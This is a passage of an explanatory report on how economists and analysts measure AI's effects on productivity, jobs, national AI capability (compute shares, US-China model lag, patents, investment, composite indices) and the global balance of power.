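Output per hour is a more demanding test of displacement. If AI took over 2% of all working hours and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 2%. Large-scale displacement without a rise in output per hour would be odd unless output had fallen too. But output per hour can also rise when a recession closes the least efficient firms, and its quarterly growth is noisy. The Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 put growth at an annual rate of 4.9%, compared with 1.9% over the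 year to that quarter.

### Total factor productivity

Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, which matters when companies are spending heavily on data centres. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth that extra capital and extra hours don't explain:

TFP growth = output growth − *a* × capital growth − (1 − *a*) × growth in hours

Here *a* is capital's share of income. If *a* is 0.4 and output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, TFP growth is 3 − 1.6 − 0.6, or 0.8%. Output per hour grows by about 2%, but 1.2 points of that come from more capital per hour worked.

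In the Stanford lab's June 2026 release, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was in line with recent levels. Computing and other information-processing equipment had recovered to its early-2000s share of firms' equipment, which the lab rates as mild evidence of transformation. Firms have therefore been investing more in computing without any visible gain in efficiency.

One explanation is that early investment hides the gains. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and sales of $10 million. Ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI, and sales drop to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, because the accounts don't count the new way of working as something the firm produced. The next year, all 100 serve customers and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured output per worker rises by 28%, although the real improvement on the old method is 15%. Erik Brynjolfsson and two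 colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

The OECD's economists also expect a delay, for a similar reason. According to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026), they estimate that adoption so far has created room for an extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of yearly growth in multifactor productivity (another name for TFP), but say the data do not yet fully reflect these gains because firms still have to reorganise and invest. In a European Central Bank survey reported by Hürriyet Daily News, however, 56% of people who use AI at work said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting AI's results.

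The argument that productivity gains from AI are delayed would explain their absence equally well if they were never going to arrive. It would be more convincing if firms that reorganised early pulled ahead of similar firms that did not. Researchers could check this without waiting for national figures, which would be slow to settle the matter. If total factor productivity (TFP) growth typically differs from its average by a percentage point each year, economists would need about 25 years of data to distinguish a lasting rise of 0.4 points from chance, even if they knew the earlier average exactly.

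### Displacement, recession or an ageing workforce?

AI displacement, a recession and an ageing workforce can produce some of the same signs, but each should produce a different combination. The table shows what economists would expect from each one alone.

| Figure | AI displaces work | Recession | Ageing workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | fall in exposed occupations | fall almost everywhere | stay high as firms replace retirees |
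| Unemployment | rises, mainly in exposed occupations | rises widely | stays low |
| Participation, ages 25 to 54 | falls if people give up looking | dips, then recovers | little change |
| Output per hour | grows faster | often weak at first | little direct change |
| Labour's share | falls | often rises at first, as profits drop | little change |

The most useful sign of displacement is falling employment in occupations exposed to AI, together with faster growth in output per hour while total output is still rising. A recession would not produce this combination, because output would be falling. Ageing could also reduce employment in exposed occupations, but employers would then struggle to fill those jobs. As of late 2026, evidence from job adverts in France, Germany and Sweden is consistent with displacement, although Sweden's vacancies fell for less exposed workers as well as exposed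 ones. American unemployment and total factor productivity do not fit this pattern.

All three can happen at once in a real economy. If retirements remove 1% of workers while AI takes over 1% of the work, unemployment may not change. Recessions are even harder to account for, because displacement may happen during them. Arquié told the press agency that European firms are still unsure how to adopt AI, but that companies forced to save money in a recession automate on a large scale. Layoffs would then look like those of any other downturn, and economists would have to wait for the recovery to see whether jobs exposed to AI return along with output.

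## How is a country's AI capability measured?

A country's AI capability is its ability to build and use AI, which depends on the chips, models, skilled people and money it can draw on. Analysts measure these components separately, and some then combine them into one score. The United States is far ahead in computing power and China is far ahead in patents. Their best models appear almost equal or half a year apart, depending on the test.

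### Counting computing power

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count misleads. Epoch AI converts each type into H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of one chip / operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, not its speed on a real job.

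Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips linked to work together) and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these figures, gives them as shares of its own dataset rather than of the world total. Analysts can list only the clusters they hear about, and Chinese owners disclose less. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

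Uneven coverage can distort countries' shares of compute even if every entry in the list is right. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute, China has 15 and all other countries have 15. If analysts find half of the United States' compute, a quarter of China's and 40% of the rest, they record 35, 3.75 and 6 units. China's share of the list is 8%, although its true share is 15%.

Epoch AI now also uses satellite images, which can reveal sites that owners say little about. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available. *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 Epoch AI's data-centre explorer covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

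In October 2026 Epoch AI published national shares of AI compute, using a method that doesn't require locating data centers. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese site yam News, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI adds the chips China makes for itself. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

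The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch AI's yearly figures as 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The share for the whole period since 2022 is close to the recent figures because the supply of new compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the early years add little to the total. China received 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

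One estimate covers known clusters at a single date and the other covers where chips have gone since 2022, so the difference between China's 15% and 10% is not evidence of a decline.

### Where chips stand, who owns them and who may use them

A government can regulate or seize the chips on its territory, but they may belong to someone else, who may rent them to others. Epoch AI's list of clusters has separate columns for country, owner and users, and these often differ. According to the entry for the planned expansion of a cluster in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The listed users of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, are American companies and G42, an Emirati technology company.

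The American lead over China varies widely with the definition.

| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| New compute, by destination, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Compute, by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 13 to 1 |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The ownership ratio is the largest partly because American companies also own chips abroad. The Chinese figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

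Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute, and including these chips raises China's share from 5% to roughly 8%. The range is about as wide as China's legal stock. Smuggled chips would make up about 18% of China's compute at the low end and 55% at the high end.

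Some evidence of chip smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the two countries may classify or value the same goods differently.

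On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added estimates of smuggled chips to its ownership data, so figures for China's share published before and after that date are not comparable. Two weeks earlier, it had removed about a million H100-equivalents that it had counted by mistake. These made up around 5% of the world total, about as much as Epoch then attributed to all Chinese companies together.

A country's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power, and puts China's share at around 11%. Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, so a country that depends on them looks stronger when analysts measure power. Smuggled chips may also explain some of the difference, if the forecast drew on the later data.

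The hardest thing to establish is who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 8% of the world total. Google owns about 25%, but divides it among its own research, cloud customers and services such as advertising and search. A country's total therefore overstates what its leading laboratories have for building models.

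Access rules also complicate the measurement of computing power. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) separates public supercomputers, company clusters and cloud services because each is open to different people. A highly ranked supercomputer may be unsuitable for training AI models or closed to outside researchers. Current American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, with some restrictions, so American export controls limit the chips China owns more than the chips it may use.

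Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring how much of a country's compute it controls itself:

AI sovereignty = compute under the country's own control / all compute it uses

If a country uses 100 units and controls 30, its score is 0.3, and it could lose the other 70 in a dispute with the owners. Clancy and Naugle call the measure notional, and nobody has calculated it for real countries. An analyst would first have to decide whether, for example, France controls an American company's data centre on French soil.

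### Huawei against Nvidia

Domestic chip production shows how much compute China could build without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI compared the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

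Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as powerful, so its output of computing power is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would reach only 6%.

Huawei doesn't publish its production, so Epoch AI estimated it from the supply of memory, the main limit on the company's output. It estimated that 750,000 chips would use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory could supply about 430,000 older chips, and new high-speed memory, most of it Chinese, about 320,000 more. The total is about 1.5 million, which matches the number that Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives about 4% for 2026, though it assumes two million Huawei chips.

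The 4% figure compares theoretical arithmetic speed, but some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast. For a job that spends most of its time reading memory, such as producing a long answer word by word, Nvidia's advantage per chip would be closer to twofold than sevenfold. However, Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than the 4% implies.

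The unit also affects measured growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who uses only H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

Huawei's output leaves out some of the AI chips China has, because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips, both smuggled and, until recently, legal. It also includes chips with foreign parts, so it overstates what China can make on its own. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock of foreign parts in 2026.

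### From test scores to months

A gap in test scores is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. They take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. The scores below are invented.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 140 | 144 | 150 | 153 |
| Best Chinese model | 132 | 137 | 141 | 147 |

In October, the Chinese model scores 147 and trails by six points. The first American model to score at least 147 appeared in July, so the lag is three months. If the analyst instead draws a straight line between the American scores for April and July, the line passes 147 in mid-May, and the lag is four and a half months. Both methods are reasonable, and a difference of six weeks matters when the lag is only a few months.

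The lag also depends on how fast the leader is improving:

lag in months = 12 × score gap / points the leader gains in a year

A six-point gap is a six-month lag if the leader gains 12 points a year, and a three-month lag if it gains 24. The lag can therefore shorten because American models are improving faster, even if Chinese models are not catching up in points.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that found the same lag. The analysis used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 in which the lag ranges from three to eight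 months.

Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a very different impression. According to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*, the 2026 edition found that the performance gap between the US and China had effectively closed, with Anthropic's leading model only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival in March. Heffernan gives their scores as 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote for the better of two answers.

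The 2.7% is not a useful number, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing a single vote. The difference of 39 points is more informative, since the scale is built so that it predicts how often one model beats another:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model wins about 56% of the comparisons. In February 2025, when R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was five points behind, the figure was 51%. Most users would struggle to notice either difference.

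Models that score almost equally on Arena can still be half a year apart on harder tests. Arena users vote on answers to everyday questions, which several models may already answer well, and they can't easily judge an advanced proof or a long program. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concentrates on abilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent American models. That finding doesn't give the lag in months, but it suggests that the lag differs between abilities and that a single figure would hide this.

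| Evidence | What it compares | Gap between the countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index 2026 | People's preferences between answers | 2.7%, or 39 Arena points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined scores on many tests | about 6.5 months |
| Joint US–UK assessment of Kimi K3 | Cyber tasks | "significantly below" American models |

The lag also doesn't measure what China could do alone. The Institute for Progress estimated that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute would, by itself, put American models 13 months ahead. It attributed the loss of roughly half that lead to distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Nobody can check the 13-month estimate by experiment, and Chinese engineers may instead have found more efficient methods than it assumes.

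Tests also cover only models that testers can access. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Chinese companies may hold models back too, although most publish their best ones for anyone to download. The lag measured on public models is therefore more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it.

Another way to measure a country's AI capability is to count its notable models, which doesn't require test scores. Stanford lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) cites Stanford's figures for 2024 as 40 and 15. China's total doubled in a year, but the count depends on someone's judgment of which models are notable, and it gives a minor model the same weight as the best one.

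### People, papers and patents

Comparisons of countries' AI talent depend on whether analysts count researchers by where they studied or where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Suppose 55 of 100 top researchers studied in China and 20 of those now work in the United States. China then has 55 researchers by education but at most 35 by workplace, plus any it has attracted from elsewhere. Counting by education favours China because of its large universities, while counting by workplace favours the United States because it attracts foreigners. 80,000 Hours reports that more Chinese researchers are now staying at home, so the two counts may move closer together.

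Estimates of the wider AI workforce are less reliable. Prabhakar and colleagues chose not to combine them into one ranking because the sources define AI jobs differently. A country that counts every software developer who uses an AI tool will look much better staffed than one that counts only people who build models.

China leads on the number of papers and total citations, while the United States leads on citations per paper and, narrowly, on the 100 most cited papers. These are Stanford's figures for 2024, as reported by The News International.

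| Share of the world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| Citations of AI papers | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| The 100 most cited AI papers | 46 papers | 41 papers |
| AI patents | 12.1% | 74.2% |

The United States' share of citations is 1.66 times its share of papers, and China's is 1.16 times, so the average American paper received about 43% more citations than the average Chinese paper. China's position has also improved among the most cited papers. In 2021, it had 33 of the top 100 and the United States had 64. Researchers tend to cite colleagues they know, so part of China's rise could reflect more Chinese researchers citing one another.

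The patent figures have changed even more. The American share of AI patents fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, though this doesn't mean that American companies invented less, because a share also falls when other countries' totals grow. A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, so a simple count gives an invention protected in one country the same weight as one worth protecting in twenty. Counting only inventions patented in several countries would be a fairer comparison. Patent counts also leave out methods that companies keep secret, as the leading American laboratories largely do.

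### Investment and revenue

The United States leads China by a wide margin in AI spending. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The comparison understates Chinese spending because the state finances much of it through public funds that don't count as private investment. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related equipment in 2026, and four large Chinese ones will spend $102 billion. That is a ratio of about 7.5 to 1, and the figures include money the companies earned themselves, which private investment leaves out.

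Revenue measures how much customers pay for a country's AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison leaves out Google and Microsoft, so the gap between the two countries is probably larger.

Revenue can understate how much a company's models are used, because a company that charges a tenth as much as a competitor for the same amount of use earns a tenth as much. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free, and people who run those models on their own machines pay the developer nothing. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models, Chinese models often lead in the amount of text processed, according to Heffernan. But programmers who shop around for models are probably more sensitive to price than most users, so this figure likely overstates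 Chinese models' share of total use.

The American lead is clearer in the general public's use of chatbots. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Weekly counts leave out most people who use a chatbot only once a month, so the gap in monthly users is even wider.

### Combining the parts into one score

A composite index weights several figures and adds them into a single score. For example, country A might score 90 out of 100 on compute and 50 on talent, while country B scores 30 and 95.

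| Weights (compute, talent) | Country A | Country B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 70 | 62.5 | A |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 62 | 75.5 | B |

The ranking changed only because the weights did. If *w* is the weight on compute, A scores 50 + 40*w* and B scores 95 − 65*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 45/105, or about 0.43, and A ranks first at any higher weight. Publishing that threshold would tell readers more than publishing only the winner.

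Adding the scores also assumes that plenty of talent can make up for a lack of chips. If each is of little use without the other, multiplying the scores is more realistic. The square root of the product is 67 for A and 53 for B, so A's lead widens from 7.5 points to 14. A now ranks first if compute has a weight of only 37% or more.

Li and Yin's index gives the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They weighted its seven dimensions partly by expert judgement, and the table shows each country's points in each dimension.

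| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The United States stays ahead under most changes to the weights. If all seven dimensions counted equally, it would score about 68 and China about 61. China would come first only if social impact, which covers the spread of AI in daily life, counted for more than about 31% of the total instead of 10%.

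The size of the lead is less certain. Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 of the 8.7 points, the same as industry, which has twice the weight. The policy dimension includes parts of another organisation's index of government readiness and a count of policy documents, but a country can publish a policy without carrying it out. Without this dimension, the lead shrinks to under six points.

Scaling can matter as much as weighting. Li and Yin score each indicator against fixed low and high values, so a country's score doesn't change when another country joins the comparison. But someone has to choose those values. If $300 billion of private investment scored 100, the 2025 figures would give the United States 95 and China 4. If it took $1 trillion to score 100, they would get 29 and 1. The gap would shrink by more than two thirds, as it would if the weight on investment were cut by that much.

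Size also raises a country's score on the index. Li and Yin scored seven Chinese regions, and the highest, the area around Shanghai, reached 40.0, compared with 59.4 for China as a whole. An average of the regions could not exceed the highest regional score, so the national score must depend largely on totals. A small country with excellent universities and widespread use of AI would therefore score badly.

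Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by combining dozens of indicators on subjects such as research, investment and policy. Its 2024 edition put the United States first and China second. Users can change the weights to see whether a ranking depends on them. They can also look for weights that favour a particular country, and a reader who sees only the resulting chart may not notice.

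The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took another approach in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published a method for assessing countries instead of a ranking. It sorts the relevant factors into four pillars: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Analysts then work through four steps:

1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as selling more AI abroad.
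2. Pick indicators for that outcome.
3. Analyse the data.
4. Draw up policy options.

GAO divides the indicators into drivers, which cause or enable an outcome, and signals, which describe progress towards it. For exports of AI, the number of engineers would be a driver and foreign sales a signal. Mixing the two in one score can count the same strength twice, because good engineers raise both figures. Separate scores also reveal when a country has many engineers but few sales abroad, a problem that a combined score would hide.

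The method also separates developing AI from deploying it. GAO notes that a country can be competitive without doing both, and that one that mainly develops AI may miss the long-term benefits of using it. This distinction could decide how the hypothetical countries A and B rank. An analyst comparing their ability to train the largest models would give compute most of the weight and rank A first. If the question were which country could better bring AI into its hospitals, the analyst would probably rank B first, because hospitals can rent computing from abroad but need trained people on site.

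## What would show that AI has changed the balance of power?

A country can lead in AI without becoming more powerful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supposes that the United States or China has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) or is about to. AGI is AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of tasks. The report argues that this "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", and that the country would still have to use the technology for something valuable, and do so more cheaply than by other means.

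Power can mean a state's resources, such as money, soldiers and factories, or its influence, meaning what it can get others to do and what it can refuse to do under pressure. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for a long-running dataset on states and wars, defines power as influence but explains how to measure resources. It warns that the two are not identical. Resources are much easier to count, so changes in them usually show up first.

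### Two measures of national resources

The best-known measure of resources is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which forms part of the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. It is the average of a state's share of the world total in six quantities:

CINC = (military spending + military personnel + iron and steel production + energy use + total population + urban population) / 6

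A state with all of the world's soldiers, steel, people and other resources counted by the Composite Index of National Capability would score 1. The United States had the highest score on record in 1945, according to the *cow_nmc* page of the guide to peacesciencer, software that political scientists use.

The official scores end in 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT. The table gives a rough equivalent for 2024, using rounded public statistics and a broader definition of "urban" than the project's.

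| Share of world total, 2024 (approximate) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 37% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 7% | 10% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 53% |
| Energy use | 16% | 27% |
| Total population | 4% | 17% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Average (CINC) | 0.12 | 0.23 |

China's score is almost twice the US score, but steel accounts for much of the difference. Without steel, the averages would be 0.14 and 0.17. China was also ahead in 2007, at 0.20 to 0.14, so its lead cannot be evidence of generative AI's effects.

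The index is sensitive to errors in single figures. In one release, a typing mistake gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11. The urban population series also has a measurement break in 2002, when the project switched to a different United Nations definition.

AI could move few of the six inputs soon. Governments can change military spending within a year or two, and a rise in the American share from 37% to 42% would add about 0.008 to the country's CINC score. AI affects energy use most directly, but the effect is tiny. *AI's Economic Winners*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030. Even if the whole increase took place in the United States, the country's share of world energy use would rise by less than one percentage point and its CINC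 score by less than 0.002. Steel production would change only if AI led to a building boom, and population would hardly change.

The index could even fall when a country's military became stronger. If the United States replaced half of its soldiers with autonomous weapons that fought better, its CINC would fall by about 0.006. Because the index is designed to be comparable back to 1816, it cannot easily capture the effect of a technology that replaces people.

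The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to counting gross resources at all. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A large population produces a lot but also needs food, policing and care, which leaves less to spend on power. China in 1840 had a larger economy than Britain and lost the First Opium War. Since nobody publishes a full account of national liabilities, Beckley uses a stand-in:

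power = GDP × GDP per head

GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The table shows rounded 2025 estimates, with Chinese output converted first at market exchange rates and then at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China.

| | GDP | GDP per head | Product (trillions × thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31 trillion | $90,000 | 2,790 |
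| China, market exchange rates | $19.5 trillion | $14,000 | 273 |
| China, purchasing power parity | $41 trillion | $29,000 | 1,189 |

The American score is about ten times China's at market exchange rates and 2.3 times China's at purchasing power parity. Market rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad, such as foreign chips, while purchasing power parity better reflects what it can spend on soldiers' pay and domestically made weapons. China is well ahead on CINC, so the ranking depends on the measure. An analyst who wants to know whether AI has changed the balance should therefore track changes in one measure over time rather than which country ranks first.

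Beckley's measure would respond to AI much more than CINC would, because it multiplies GDP by GDP per head. The score therefore depends on the square of GDP, and a 10% rise in GDP raises it by 21% if population stays the same. The CFR essay quotes two very different forecasts of AI's effect on the American economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects total factor productivity to rise by at most 0.66% over ten years, while Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. If GDP rose by the full amount of each gain, the American score after ten years would be at most about 1.3% higher on Acemoglu's forecast and about 43% higher on Anthropic's. Anthropic sells the models, and its estimate extrapolates from how people use them.

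Even a 43% gain for the United States would change the balance only if China gained less. For China to match the United States at market exchange rates, its GDP would have to grow about 3.2-fold relative to America's. If AI let China's economy grow two percentage points faster than America's every year, that would take almost 60 years.

### Five ways AI could change power

In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. He describes his method as informed speculation and argues that each mechanism has limits. The table's first column lists his mechanisms. The other columns are inferences about how each would appear in data, and Stokes might choose different figures.

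| Stokes's mechanism | Figure to watch | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth and greater productive capacity | One country's productivity growth compared with its rival's | The gap widens for several years | Growth rises equally in both, or in neither |
| Influence over the world's information | Opinions of people who use a country's chatbots | Views move towards the supplier country's positions | Users' views change no more than those of similar non-users |
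| New military capabilities | Results of battles and exercises, compared with forecasts based on older forces | The side with better AI keeps doing better than expected | Its advantage fades once opponents adapt |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Cost of serious AI accidents as a share of GDP | Losses fall heavily on one country | Losses are small, or similar in both |
| Downstream political effects | Share of planned AI projects that opposition stops | Many more stop in one country than in the other | Opposition has little effect on building |

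Growth is the easiest mechanism to test because the United States and China both publish national accounts, though outsiders trust China's less. Heavy spending on data centres can by itself raise American output per hour, so the comparison should also cover total factor productivity, which RAND, an American research organisation, treats as a separate component. A rise that came only from investment would still add to American resources, but it would end when the investment did.

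*The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI could transform international security most acutely through information. Chatbot use alone is weak evidence of such an effect, because people who already like a country may be more willing to use its products. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers in a third country to an American or a Chinese chatbot for several months and survey their opinions before and after.

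Public evidence on the military mechanism is mostly about intentions. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, links to a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what the army wanted to buy, so a count of delivered systems would be a better indicator. Even delivered systems may not win wars. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that superior intelligence is worth less in war than people expect, because adversaries quickly learn to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a genius playing against someone who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds on average, the same as anybody else. This limit applies only to outguessing the enemy, since war also rewards speed, production and good information about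 the enemy.

Accidents can reverse the advantage of leading in AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes judging countries by their gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gained 4% of GDP from AI and lost 2.5% to accidents would net 1.5%, less than the 2% netted by a country that gained 3% and lost 1%. Nobody publishes accident costs by country, and a country that discloses its accidents would look worse than one that hides them. An accident that cost two countries the same share of GDP would make both poorer without changing the balance between them.

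Political effects are already visible in the United States. The CFR essay describes state governments resisting new data centres over the cost of living, jobs and the environment. It also cites an Ipsos survey in which the people most pessimistic about AI's effect on their economy all lived in rich countries. China's government, by contrast, stages expos and robot fights to build enthusiasm. Whether the resistance weakens American power depends on how much computing capacity it stops. Firms can also build abroad, which would reduce the capacity located in the United States but not the capacity American firms own.

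*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, divides the subject into three dimensions. Two of them, military force and national resources, overlap with Stokes's list. The third is a state's ability to understand and adapt to changing conditions. A government that used AI to spot a crisis a week earlier would gain power, but official statistics would not record the gain.

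Stokes adds that AGI might not arrive at a single visible moment. That would make its effects harder to measure, because before-and-after comparisons need a date, and analysts who chose different dates could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

### Spread or invention?

Stokes's mechanisms leave open whether a country gains more from building the best AI or from using good AI widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that wide use matters more in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, can improve almost every industry. Ding argues that they shift the balance of power over decades, in favour of the country that spreads them furthest through its economy.

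Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But the United States pulled ahead in productivity, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and Japan never overtook it. If AI follows this pattern, a country needs many people who can apply AI in factories, hospitals and offices more than it needs a few leading laboratories. Three cases are a small sample, however, and in each one the winning country differed from its rivals in many other ways.

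According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the US government concentrates on the most advanced models and chips, while the Chinese government concentrates on rapid adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports. These strategies don't show whether either country has succeeded, and Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

The United States doesn't lead in use either. The CFR essay reports Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among the highest and the United States in 24th place. Ding's argument depends on how deeply firms have built AI into their work, which this count doesn't measure. Deep use seems to be rare. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% reported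 significant use.

The opposing view is that AI will spread too quickly for any of this to matter. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, from a widely read essay series on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), forecasts a century of military advances in less than a decade. It describes economic growth of tens of percent a year as plausible and predicts that the leader's economy will dwarf the others within ten years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also warns that AI could alter the balance of power, and urges the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

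The first-mover case depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose that the leader's economy starts growing at 30% a year while the follower's still grows at 3%, and that the follower reaches 30% after a delay. The leader's extra advantage is then:

advantage = (1.30 / 1.03)^(delay in years)

| Delay before the follower catches up | Leader's economy, relative to the follower's, gains |
|---|---|
| Six months | 12% |
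| Two years | 59% |
| Ten years | about tenfold |

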